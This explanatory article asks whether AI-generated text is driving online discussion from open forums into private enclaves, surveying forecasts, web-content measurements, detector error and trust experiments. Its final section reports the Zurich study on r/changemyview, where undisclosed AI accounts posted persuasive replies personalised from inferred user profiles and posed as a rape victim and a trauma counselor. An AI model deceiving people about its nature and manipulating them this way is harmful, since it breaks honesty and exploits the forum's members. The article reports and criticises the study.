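# Will AI-generated content push public knowledge into closed, trusted enclaves?

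## What does it mean for public knowledge to close, and where does the prediction come from?

An open forum is an online space that anyone can read and almost anyone can join and post in. Examples include Reddit's public boards, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the comment threads under many blogs. Forums like these hold a good deal of what people know about fixing boilers or configuring servers. An enclave admits members by invitation, a friend's recommendation, payment or proof of identity, and outsiders cannot read what members write. Private groups on WhatsApp and Signal are enclaves, and so are many servers on the chat platform Discord. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to produce passable forum posts at almost no cost, and several writers have predicted that people who want to talk to other humans will leave open forums for enclaves.

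When discussion moves from open forums into private groups, the public loses a record that strangers can search, correct and reuse. Suppose somebody asks in 2016 why a certain dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle, and a repairer answers. In a group chat, the answer helps the handful of people present, but on an open forum a search engine lists it, and over the next decade several thousand strangers with the same dishwasher find it without the repairer having to answer again. One of them reports in 2019 that the fix fails on newer machines, and another copies the corrected version into a repair guide.

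Economists classify goods by whether use depletes them and whether people can practically be kept from using them. A public good, such as a street light, is open to everyone and is not depleted by use. A club good, such as a members' swimming pool, is open only to some people and does not run out either, at least until it gets crowded. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is hard to keep people out of and can run out. The archive of an open forum is close to a pure public good, and the same discussion held in an enclave is a club good. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) treats online knowledge as a commons, a resource that many people share and maintain, while granting that one person's reading of a digital text leaves no less of it for the next. The resource that can run out is mostly the time and patience of the volunteers who answer, correct and moderate, and a flood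 of machine-written posts would use it up.

### Three ways to close

A site can close to readers, to new writers or to crawlers, and it can do any one of these without the others.

Knowledge closes to readers when reading it requires an account or a membership. The mildest version is a login wall, which requires only a free account. Birchler (2026), *How AI is pushing the open web into closed platforms*, is open only to paying subscribers, and everyone else sees the title, a two-sentence summary and a request to subscribe.

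When a site closes to new writers, anyone can still read its pages, but only some people can add to them. Wikipedia does this by preventing brand-new accounts from editing articles that attract vandals.

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages for search engines, archives or AI developers. A newspaper may let people read its articles for free but refuse AI developers' crawlers. It usually does this by naming them in robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site does not want. Crawler operators can ignore the file, so some sites also block the crawlers outright.

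A source can be closed to some groups and open to others. New writers cannot edit the protected Wikipedia article, but crawlers can copy all of it. A Discord server with a public invitation link is nearly the reverse, since anyone with an account can join and write, but search engines do not list the messages and strangers who have not heard of the server will not find it. The losses also differ. If the dishwasher forum admits only vetted writers, its readers keep the whole record but lose the chance to add a correction. If it refuses AI crawlers, human visitors may notice nothing, but developers of future models who respect the refusal lose the text. If it closes to readers, strangers lose access to the record.

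One kind of closure sometimes leads to another. A login wall stops most crawlers as well as most casual visitors. A site that blocks search engines' crawlers as well as AI developers' drops out of search results, so many people who would have read it never learn that it exists.

### The dark forest and the cozyweb

The prediction is older than the technology people now blame. In May 2019 Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, published the essay "The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet" in his newsletter. He took the name from the science fiction of Liu Cixin, in which the universe seems empty because any civilization that reveals its position is destroyed, and the survivors have learned to keep quiet. Strickler thought people online were learning the same lesson. In *The internet is dying on the outside but growing on the inside* (October 2025), he quotes his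 original diagnosis that the mainstream web had become "a relentless competition for power" and that a growing part of the population had gone into hiding to avoid it.

The writer Venkatesh Rao replied to Strickler in *the extended internet universe*. Metalabel, which later collected these essays, dates Strickler's to 19 May and Rao's to 24 May. Rao called the hiding places the "cozyweb": Slack workspaces, messaging apps, private groups, shared folders and email. People there copy and paste text and screenshots from one private stream to another, instead of following links from page to page as they do on the public web. Much of what they share is hard to search for and doesn't last long. Rao noticed that these spaces had better tools for keeping people out than for linking to anything. He also proposed that an online space can have only two of three qualities: being free, being open to the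 public and being good. Wikipedia doesn't fit this rule well, but volunteer forums do face the pressure he described, because quality requires either money or unpaid work.

Strickler blamed people and companies competing for market, political and social power. Rao listed motives from a liking for privacy and small groups to "fear and PTSD". Neither man was writing about language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The designer Maggie Appleton, in an early illustrated version of the theory, drew the predators as advertisers, tracking bots, clickbait creators and trolls. *a generated web*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that language models cannot be the root cause of a retreat people were describing in 2019. They could still have sped it up, but any estimate of how many people AI has driven into private chats has to exclude those who were already moving there.

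### Generative AI enters the story

In *The Expanding Dark Forest and Generative AI*, a talk given at a Sydney conference in October 2023, Appleton said that the forest was about to grow. A person needs hours to research and write a post, while a model can produce a thousand words for a fraction of a cent, so she expected a vast supply of mediocre text. She also expected agents, programs that plan and post on their own, to become hard to tell from people. Readers would then have to work harder to find other people, and everyone would have to prove they were human.

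From this she drew predictions that match the three kinds of closing fairly well. Private groups would vet newcomers more strictly. Authors would put their best writing behind paywalls. Sites would block scraping or charge heavily for bulk access to their data, as Twitter and Reddit had begun to do that year. She thought people would come to trust only those they, or someone they knew, had met in person. She worried that this would disadvantage people with disabilities, people with small children, and people who couldn't afford to live in a big city.

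Appleton describes two separate motives for closing. One is noise, where people leave because they cannot find each other among the machine-made posts. The other is scraping, where authors close their pages because AI developers copy their work and give nothing back. Scraping would push authors to close their pages even on a forum with no AI-written posts. She also sketched a future that conflicts with her forecast, in which everyone reads the web through a personal language model that flags generated text and finds original sources. If such filters worked, noise would matter less, and open forums might remain usable.

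By 2025 many people had conflated her forecast with the "dead internet theory". Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, traces that theory to a 2021 forum post by the user IlluminatiPirate. In its full form, it is a conspiracy theory that bots and an algorithm crowd out human activity and end up controlling the population. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of the idea, places its beginnings a little earlier, in forum speculation of the late 2010s and early 2020s. The dead internet theory is about who is posting in public, while the dark forest theory is about where people have gone. Either change, bots filling a site or people leaving it, could happen without the other.

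Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit and now invests in start-ups, connected the two ideas on a podcast in October 2025. He said that so much of the internet was "now just dead" and that a "verifiably human" generation of social media would follow, since "it's all going down in the group chats now". But such a network could verify that its writers are human and still let anyone read their posts, so it need not be an enclave.

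Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, made a blunter prediction in February 2026. In a post on X quoted in gentic.news' *The Great Digital Migration* (2026), he expected human interaction to move to invite-only chats and Discord servers, leaving the open web to "agents lurking amongst the ruins". "Everything public will be Moltbook," he added. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes Moltbook as a Reddit-like network that only AI agents can post to directly, and Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* quotes its notice that humans are "welcome to observe". Moltbook bars humans from posting directly, whereas Mollick expected the rest of the public web to end up much the same because people leave.

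Rao returned to the subject in July 2026 with an essay called "Dead Forest Theory", in a section of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted. He argues that people in a dark forest are still connected but choose to keep quiet, whereas private groups are now losing contact with one another. Each group develops its own vocabulary, jokes, hierarchy and history, until an outsider could read a leaked transcript and still not understand what was happening. He denies that AI caused any of this, writing that it "merely paved the dead cowpaths", but he concedes in the same essay that each advance in generative AI gave people less reason to write anything new in public.

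The essay relies heavily on images of black holes and event horizons, and it is hard to know how literally to take them. In 2019, people connected the private groups by copying and pasting between them. People still belong to several groups at once, and Rao mentions the "occasional bridges" they build. To learn whether less now passes between groups, someone would have to track what members carry from one to another, and Rao reports no such tracking.

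### What the forecasts leave out

The whole literature has that gap. Strickler wrote of "an increasing number of the population" without saying how many. Rao's evidence in 2019 was that he had been watching the cozyweb grow for several years. Appleton searched LinkedIn for the phrase "as an AI language model" and got 16,000 hits, which is evidence of careless machine text but not of where people went. Ohanian and Mollick gave no dates or quantities in their forecasts, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether they were right.

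Enclaves are difficult to count from outside, and even a reliable count of private groups would not show whether people are leaving public forums, since people can join a group chat and go on posting in public. Some private groups are reported to be influential. Rogelberg cites the journalist Ben Smith's account of a Signal group around the investor Marc Andreessen that helped ally the technology industry with the American right. Such influence is a good reason to care about enclaves, but it is poor evidence of whether hobbyists and repairers are leaving their forums. Some of the forecasters also have a stake in the outcome. Strickler's company is building software for private groups, and Ohanian funds consumer start-ups.

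Erin Kissane raises a different objection in *against the dark forest* (wrecka.ge, 2024). She accepts that the theory describes a common anxiety, and thinks its best insight is about "context collapse", which happens when words meant for one group reach another, who read them in the worst light. But she objects that the theory reflects the worries of people in technology whose income depends on their online reputation, and overlooks the people the large platforms have hurt most. She notes that over 90 percent of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, while the company gave them 13 percent of its moderation resources.

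Kissane also objects that the image of a forest full of monsters leaves people nothing to do but hide. Platforms are dangerous because their owners designed them to reward bad behavior, and owners, governments or competitors can change the design. Retreat suits people who already have a reputation, savings and a strong network, but newcomers still have to find readers, customers or colleagues in the open. These objections are consistent with the claim that people are moving into enclaves, but they count against treating the move as inevitable. They also suggest that enclaves will disadvantage people who don't yet know any members, whatever they do for the members themselves.

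### Four claims to test

As a forecast about AI and public knowledge, the dark forest story consists of four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. If, for illustration, each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent.

1. AI-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially edited, is widespread in open forums. A great deal of it on marketing sites would not be enough.
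2. It drives people out. Contributors leave, or never start, because of the machine text and not because of the trolls, advertisers and surveillance that Strickler and Rao were already complaining about.
3. Those who leave go to enclaves. They might go nowhere, or simply ask a chatbot. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) raises this last possibility: as closed chatbot services answer more of people's questions, shared repositories get fewer visitors and so fewer contributors. Such substitution can shrink a forum in which every post is human.
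4. Knowledge is lost as a result. This could fail even if the other three hold, because members of an enclave might publish what they work out, or might work out more among themselves than they ever did in a crowded forum.

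## How much of the open web is now written by AI?

By the most careful estimate so far, 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) based this estimate on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive that regularly scans the public web. The sample covers 71 scans, starting in January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

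Other 2026 counts range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they measure different things.

### Old pages and new ones

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used only the English pages from the same archive. A detector, software that estimates whether a text is AI-written, flagged 10 percent of the 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 and over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because much of the web predates ChatGPT. For example, if 70 of 100 pages predate ChatGPT and AI wrote 10 of the other 30, AI wrote a tenth of all the pages and a third of the new ones.

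Studies that look only at new material therefore get higher numbers. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that about 35 percent of new English pages in the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took one page per site, so a content farm with a million pages counted the same as a hobbyist's blog.

The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026). Graphite, a marketing agency, sampled 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026 and ran three AI detectors on each. The share that was mostly AI-written reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6 percent in early 2025, and has stayed near 50 percent since. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their AI output because AI-written articles do badly in search results.

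AI's share of new articles has leveled off, yet its share of the whole web is growing faster than before, which is a little odd. If half of all new pages were AI-written every year, the share among all pages would climb toward half more and more slowly. The acceleration probably comes from pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product descriptions and small firms' home pages, or from owners rewriting old pages with AI. Neither study tests these explanations.

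*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites, using 15 pages from each. It found that 20.9 percent of the English-language sites it could classify from early 2026 were mostly machine-written prose, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
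|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, AI-written or AI-edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, same definition | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, AI-written or substantially AI-edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
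| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites, mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

### Correcting for detector error

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Both cover English pages in the same archive, a month apart, and both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but one team got 32.8 percent and the other 10 percent.

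Detectors make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly lets through. The flagged pages are a mixture of real catches and false alarms, and if both rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

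Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages. Nearly all of those flags must have been mistakes, so its specificity was about 0.99. For sensitivity, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English test passages, excluding those that overlapped with its training data. Applied to Pew's 10 percent, the correction gives a true share of (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.09 / 0.715, or 12.6 percent.

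So the correction barely narrows the gap. Pew's corrected figure would reach 32.8 percent only if its detector caught just 28 percent or so of AI-written pages. That is possible, because researchers choose the score at which a detector flags a page. Visokay's team flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, against Pew's 1 percent, so their cut-off was probably looser and would have caught more of the lightly edited text. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and in their data AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, the safest estimate for English is between a tenth and a third.

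Sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that a detector catches, is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-written. Graphite generated its own test articles with three recent models, and the commercial version of Pangram missed only 1.4 percent of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested a commercial Pangram detector on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated, and the detector flagged 55.2 percent. If that were the true sensitivity, correcting for it would raise Graphite's estimate from 50 percent to about 90 percent. A sample of 105 articles is too small to support that conclusion, and people may have written or reworked some of them. But the estimate clearly depends heavily on sensitivity, which researchers measure mostly on text they generated themselves.

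Where AI text is rare, false alarms are the bigger problem. He and Govindan describe a hypothetical web in which 5 percent of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Even if the detector caught every machine-written site, about one in six flagged sites would be human-written. They cut their own false-alarm rate to 0.12 percent by pooling 15 pages per site. One of the remaining mistakes was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models have more or less memorized.

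### Bot traffic and the 90 percent forecast

Two other numbers often come up in this debate, and neither measures how much text AI has written.

Bots made 57.5 percent of webpage requests in June 2026, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports the figure as support for the theory, but it measures who fetches pages, not who writes them. A crawler that downloads a repairer's 2016 post a thousand times adds a thousand requests and no text. PPC Land (2026) describes a nearly identical Cloudflare figure, 57.4 percent, as a share of traffic to HTML content over a single week. Tom's Hardware points out that people still account for most of the time spent online, since watching a film or scrolling through a feed takes few page requests. There is also no standard measure of bot traffic. The security company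 Thales puts it at 53 percent and thinks bots overtook people in 2023. Heavy bot traffic may well lead sites to block crawlers, but it is not evidence that their posts are fake.

The second is a forecast that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic by 2026, which people usually attribute to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) does contain the number, but credits it to "experts" and, in a footnote, to Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*. Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, a speaker agency's profile, gives her prediction as 90 percent by 2030. The profile is promotional and therefore weak evidence, but if it is right, Europol's report made the date four years earlier. More recently, UTS (2026), a look back from the University of Technology Sydney, gives the figure as 92 percent in one place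 and 90 in another.

For text, the forecast was far too high, unless detectors are missing much more than their makers think. Nobody can say whether it was too high for online content as a whole, because Europol's definition of synthetic media also covers images, audio and video, which none of these studies counts. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls that he once predicted 95 percent by 2025, and admits that it is "hard to measure where we are exactly". He runs Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and Schick's profile lists it among the companies she advises.

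### Is it where people share what they know?

Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the top tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, AI text appears on 11.6 percent of pages. The bottom tier holds nine-tenths of all domains, including those of hair salons, roofing contractors, dog walkers, local clubs and individuals, and AI text appears on 27.5 percent of its pages. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. AI text appears on 29.5 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of .gov and .edu pages, a wider gap than the one between the top and bottom tiers. The same paper cites an audit by Russell and colleagues, who found AI use in roughly 9 percent of American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

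Search engines keep some AI-generated content away from readers, but not all of it. UTS reports a Graphite study in which only 14 percent of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow titles, and for about two-thirds of them the top 20 results included at least one site that was mostly machine-written.

The page counts barely cover forums. Common Crawl can't collect pages behind a login or on sites that block its crawler. Visokay's team also excluded very short pages and scored each comment thread as a single document, and they say their results do not apply to social platforms. Blocking may also distort the trend. If the sites that block crawlers contain mostly human writing, human text drops out of the archive and the measured AI share rises even if nobody publishes anything new.

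The direct evidence on forums is mostly about Reddit. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments posted in 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024. They kept the nine million that were long enough to judge, and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99 percent. By that strict test, AI-written comments were a small share of the total, and a small fraction of users posted much of them. The highest monthly shares were 8.5 percent in a forum for teenagers, 7.7 percent in one on men's fashion and 6.3 percent in one for asking scientists questions. The share in the politics forum never exceeded 1.3 percent. In each of the five types of community, the share peaked in 2023. It may have fallen afterwards because the novelty wore off, or because text from newer models was harder to detect.

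Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, follow Reddit through November 2025. They compared advice communities, such as those for legal questions and technical support, with hobby communities such as knitting. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the AI-written share of posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. Comments, which contain the answers, showed no extra rise. This method can't measure the total share of AI text, because any increase common to both groups cancels out. They also excluded posts that had disappeared from the site, so their figures cover only what moderators left up.

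The result for comments is also weaker than it looks, because the study could have missed a thread full of competent AI answers. Ibrahim and Zaki tested their detectors on replies that several models wrote to real posts. Given one human reply and one from DeepSeek-V3, a model in wide use at the time, their main detector correctly identified the AI reply about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second detector was right 77% of the time, which they still didn't consider reliable.

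Reddit may not be typical either. Earlier estimates reviewed by La Cava and colleagues put AI text at about 2.5 percent on Reddit, but around 40 percent on the question site Quora and the blogging site Medium. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found significant AI content in up to 5 percent of 2,909 new English articles collected from August 2024. New articles make up a small fraction of the encyclopedia.

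The first claim in the dark forest story is that AI-written text is widespread in open forums. This therefore looks true of Quora but not of Reddit, at least up to late 2025 and as far as detectors can measure. Most AI text is on commercial pages that few other sites link to, where strangers never pooled their knowledge. The big gap in the evidence is forum comments from 2026, written with models whose text the free detectors mostly miss.

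## Why would AI-written text make people leave an open forum?

Even a modest amount of AI-written text could empty a forum if readers can't tell which posts are AI-written. The reasoning comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 description of a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer only what an average car is worth, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so some of them withdraw. The average car then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market. In the extreme case, only lemons are left.

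Forum writers earn attention rather than money. A repairer who explains how to fix a dishwasher gets readers, thanks and follow-up questions. If readers come to expect junk, they open fewer posts, so even the repairer's careful answer loses readers.

Suppose reading a post takes one minute, a good post by a person is worth three minutes to the reader, and a bad post is worth nothing. If a share p of posts is good, reading a post gains the reader 3p − 1 minutes on average, so reading is worthwhile only while more than a third of posts are good.

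Suppose a forum gets 60 good posts and 40 worthless ones a day, each post takes a minute to read, and a good one is worth three minutes to the reader. The average post then gives a net gain of 0.8 minutes. If AI adds 60 worthless posts a day, only 37.5 percent of posts are good, and the net gain falls to an eighth of a minute. Some readers drift away, and the careful writers notice that fewer people reply. If the forum then loses 15 of its 60 good posts, only 31 percent of the remaining 145 are good, and the average post takes more time to read than it is worth. The AI posts alone would not have emptied this forum, but it empties once a quarter of its good posts are gone too.

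Real readers do better than this because they skim. If they can recognize a worthless post in ten seconds, reading is worthwhile as long as one post in 13 is good, and the forum in the example is in no danger. The risk therefore depends largely on how long readers take to recognize a bad post. They could once spot a lazy answer by its length or spelling. A language model can write a fluent, detailed answer about a dishwasher that is wrong, and the reader may not find out until after taking the machine apart.

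Votes let readers rely on other people's skimming, but they are of limited help on Reddit. Answers posted early collect more votes, and Reddit's ranking then promotes them further, according to *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026). Sarah Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions. A good answer there takes time to write, while an AI answer takes almost none. The moderators delete everything that isn't in-depth, partly to cancel the advantage of speed.

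### If the AI posts are useful

The calculation so far assumes that AI posts are worthless, which is doubtful with current models. Suppose instead that every post that isn't a good human one is an AI post worth half a minute of the reader's time. Reading is then worthwhile as long as at least a fifth of the posts are good human ones. If AI posts are worth more than a minute, reading is always worthwhile, even on a forum with no human posts.

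Some evidence suggests that AI posts can improve a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), adding a bot to group discussions widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. The bot did not make participation more even, and in one of the two studies, people in groups with the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that personalized models can make the beliefs held in a social network more accurate.

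Careful writers might leave an open forum even if the AI posts are as good as their own, because fewer people would read their work. Suppose a forum's readers have time for 60 posts a day and used to read 60 good posts by humans. If 60 AI posts of the same quality are mixed in, they will read on average only 30 of the human posts. The writers lose half their audience, even though the readers are no worse off. Readers who are happy with AI answers can also get them faster from a chatbot than from the forum.

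Some posts are also valuable only because a person wrote them. "I tried this on my own machine" is useful if somebody did. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 15 participants use an AI writing assistant to answer real posts from online mental health communities, and then interviewed them. Several said that people who post there are looking for support from a human. One thought that a person in crisis might feel worse on discovering that a reply was AI-written than if nobody had replied. On such a forum, even a well-written AI reply can leave the reader worse off. If the harm is equivalent to losing an extra minute, half of all posts have to be good before reading is worthwhile.

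### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, also from 1970, explains which readers leave first, a question Akerlof's argument doesn't address. People unhappy with a declining organization can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private one. The school then loses the parents who would have pushed it to improve.

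The forum members most sensitive to quality are the ones who notice when an answer gives the wrong part number. They also correct answers, report spam and argue about the rules. Once they leave, a forum that still looks busy may have few people left who would fix its problems.

Voice also takes effort, and some members would rather not bother. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of sites such as Stack Overflow, Reddit and the Chinese question site Zhihu. One interviewee had muted topics full of AI spam and would rather not engage "than police threads". Another clicked away whenever people fought over who had used AI. Someone who had contributed for ten years had moved to smaller specialist groups because "they still feel human". The dark forest story predicts this move, though a small group may still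 be open to readers.

Hirschman also thought that loyalty delays exit, and long-standing contributors have reputations and friends to lose. In the survey, 38 people asked for stricter controls on AI in their answers to open-ended questions. Pang and colleagues speculate that the most active members favor strict rules, while less active ones are more willing to let the fittest survive. If so, the members who matter most to a forum may complain for a long time before they leave. Eleven interviews are too few to show how often they complain or leave.

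### Suspicion and trust

Experiments have tested whether readers can recognize AI text and whether suspecting it lowers their trust. The evidence for the later steps, in which writers become discouraged and moderators become exhausted, is mostly interviews and first-hand testimony.

Most people are bad at recognizing AI text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent on text from GPT-3, an early model. But people who use language models for writing every day recognize AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Regulars on a technical forum may therefore recognize AI posts that casual visitors miss. This would save them time,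 but it would also make them more aware of how many AI posts there were.

Suspicion can lower trust even when it is wrong. In a 2019 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts and labeled none, some or all of them as AI-generated. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), readers trusted the hosts about as much when every profile carried the AI label as when none did. When only some did, readers trusted those profiles significantly less. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) calls this loss of trust the Replicant Effect and cites similar findings for chats, online dating and email. Dibia describes 13 preregistered experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not participants had already suspected it.

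Some experiments find no such penalty. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reports no effect. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, which put an AI label on AI-written misinformation and on genuine human writing. The label made no significant difference to how accurate or credible readers found either. The penalty probably depends on what the reader wants from the writer. Someone reading profiles to choose a host to stay with has more reason to care who wrote the text than someone checking a fact.

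An open forum mixes human and AI writing, so the Airbnb result is the most relevant one. It doesn't quite fit the lemons argument, because readers marked down the profiles they believed were AI-written, whereas Akerlof's buyers can't tell the cars apart and so mark down all of them. But readers who guess badly could do much the same damage. If AI wrote a fifth of a forum's posts and readers' suspicions were no better than chance, people would have written four out of five of the posts they suspected.

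All of these experiments measured ratings, so they can show that a reader thinks less of a writer, but not that either would stop visiting a forum.

### Doubt about human writers

Participants in the PeerPen interviews expected that if a writing assistant became common on Reddit, people would start to doubt even replies written without one. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". On this account, the tool's availability alone does harm, even if every assisted reply is good and well meant. But this was the participants' prediction, and nobody observed a community reacting this way.

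Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. In 4.4 percent of them, the reviewer complained that AI had written the book. The share was 5.7 percent for gardening books and 35 percent for books about generative AI, although the latter category had only 37 reviews. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which humans also produce. Dibia could not establish how many of the books were AI-written, so the number of false accusations is unknown.

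Gilbert reports that members of AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. The forum does have bots, but the accused are rarely bots and often real experts, including a famous historian with a long record of contributions. Accusers also tend to target people who learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. The moderators delete all public accusations, but they also mistakenly ban real people as bots. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after being falsely flagged.

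This complicates Hirschman's picture, because accusing someone of using AI is a kind of voice. The accuser is trying to protect the forum, but a wrong accusation may drive away an expert. Gilbert's first-hand account shows that such departures happen, but she gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it how common they are.

### The moderators' workload

Moderators can break the spiral by removing worthless posts before many people read them. In the earlier example, if moderators delete 50 of the 60 AI posts, the forum is back to 60 good posts out of 110, and reading it is well worth the time again. But if each decision takes two minutes, reviewing those 60 posts takes a volunteer two hours a day. A program can generate them in about a minute. The moderator will also have to check human posts that look suspicious.

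Gilbert writes that moderators on AskHistorians used to spend their time judging expertise and now also have to judge whether the writer is human. That leaves less time for the expert review that made the forum trustworthy. A Reddit moderator told Pang et al. that his colleagues were "stretched thin" and could not promise that the posts they approved came from people. Another moderator agreed to an interview but then withdrew, saying he had decided to leave his community.

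Moderators' written rules are easier to count than their hours. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities. Between July 2023 and November 2024, the number with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2 percent of communities. Among the largest 1 percent, the share was 17 percent. The most common reasons for the rules were quality and authenticity, and more rules dealt with images than with text. These figures are two years old, and although a rule indicates that moderators were worried, it doesn't measure their workload. There is plenty of testimony that the work has grown, but measuring the increase would require moderators to log their hours.

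### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-documented case of hidden AI commenters in an open forum happened on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts in the community without telling its members or moderators. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and the account published it, usually about 15 minutes later. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had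 guessed from their posting history. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

The personalized replies earned deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and those in the community's own style 9 percent. Human replies earned them about 3 percent of the time. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that later disappeared, so these results cover 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 137 deltas. That is about 9 percent of the 1,532 comments that moderators later released, which is less striking but still three times the human rate.

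Some of the persuasion relied on invented identities and experiences. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the released comments and found that 43 percent claimed an identity, such as a profession or a life history, and almost two-thirds appealed to first-hand experience. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), written by the volunteer moderators, listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such posts are unusually damaging lemons because they fake personal experience, which forum readers cannot get from a reference book.

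According to the draft paper, members never raised the concern that AI might be writing the comments, but this is limited evidence that nobody suspected it. Logan MacGregor, who became a moderator around the end of the experiment, told the podcast Community Signal that he had recognized one of the accounts as a bot while still an ordinary member. He thought it was part of a foreign influence campaign and did not report it. Other members may also have kept quiet about their doubts. By the time the researchers came forward, Reddit's filters had removed more than half of the accounts, but 13 were still active.

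The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told members in late April. MacGregor described the response as "collective outrage", and he personally deleted a death threat against the researchers. When the moderators complained to the university, it at first replied that the project's insights were important and its risks minimal. After the story spread, the researchers decided not to publish, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They later apologized.

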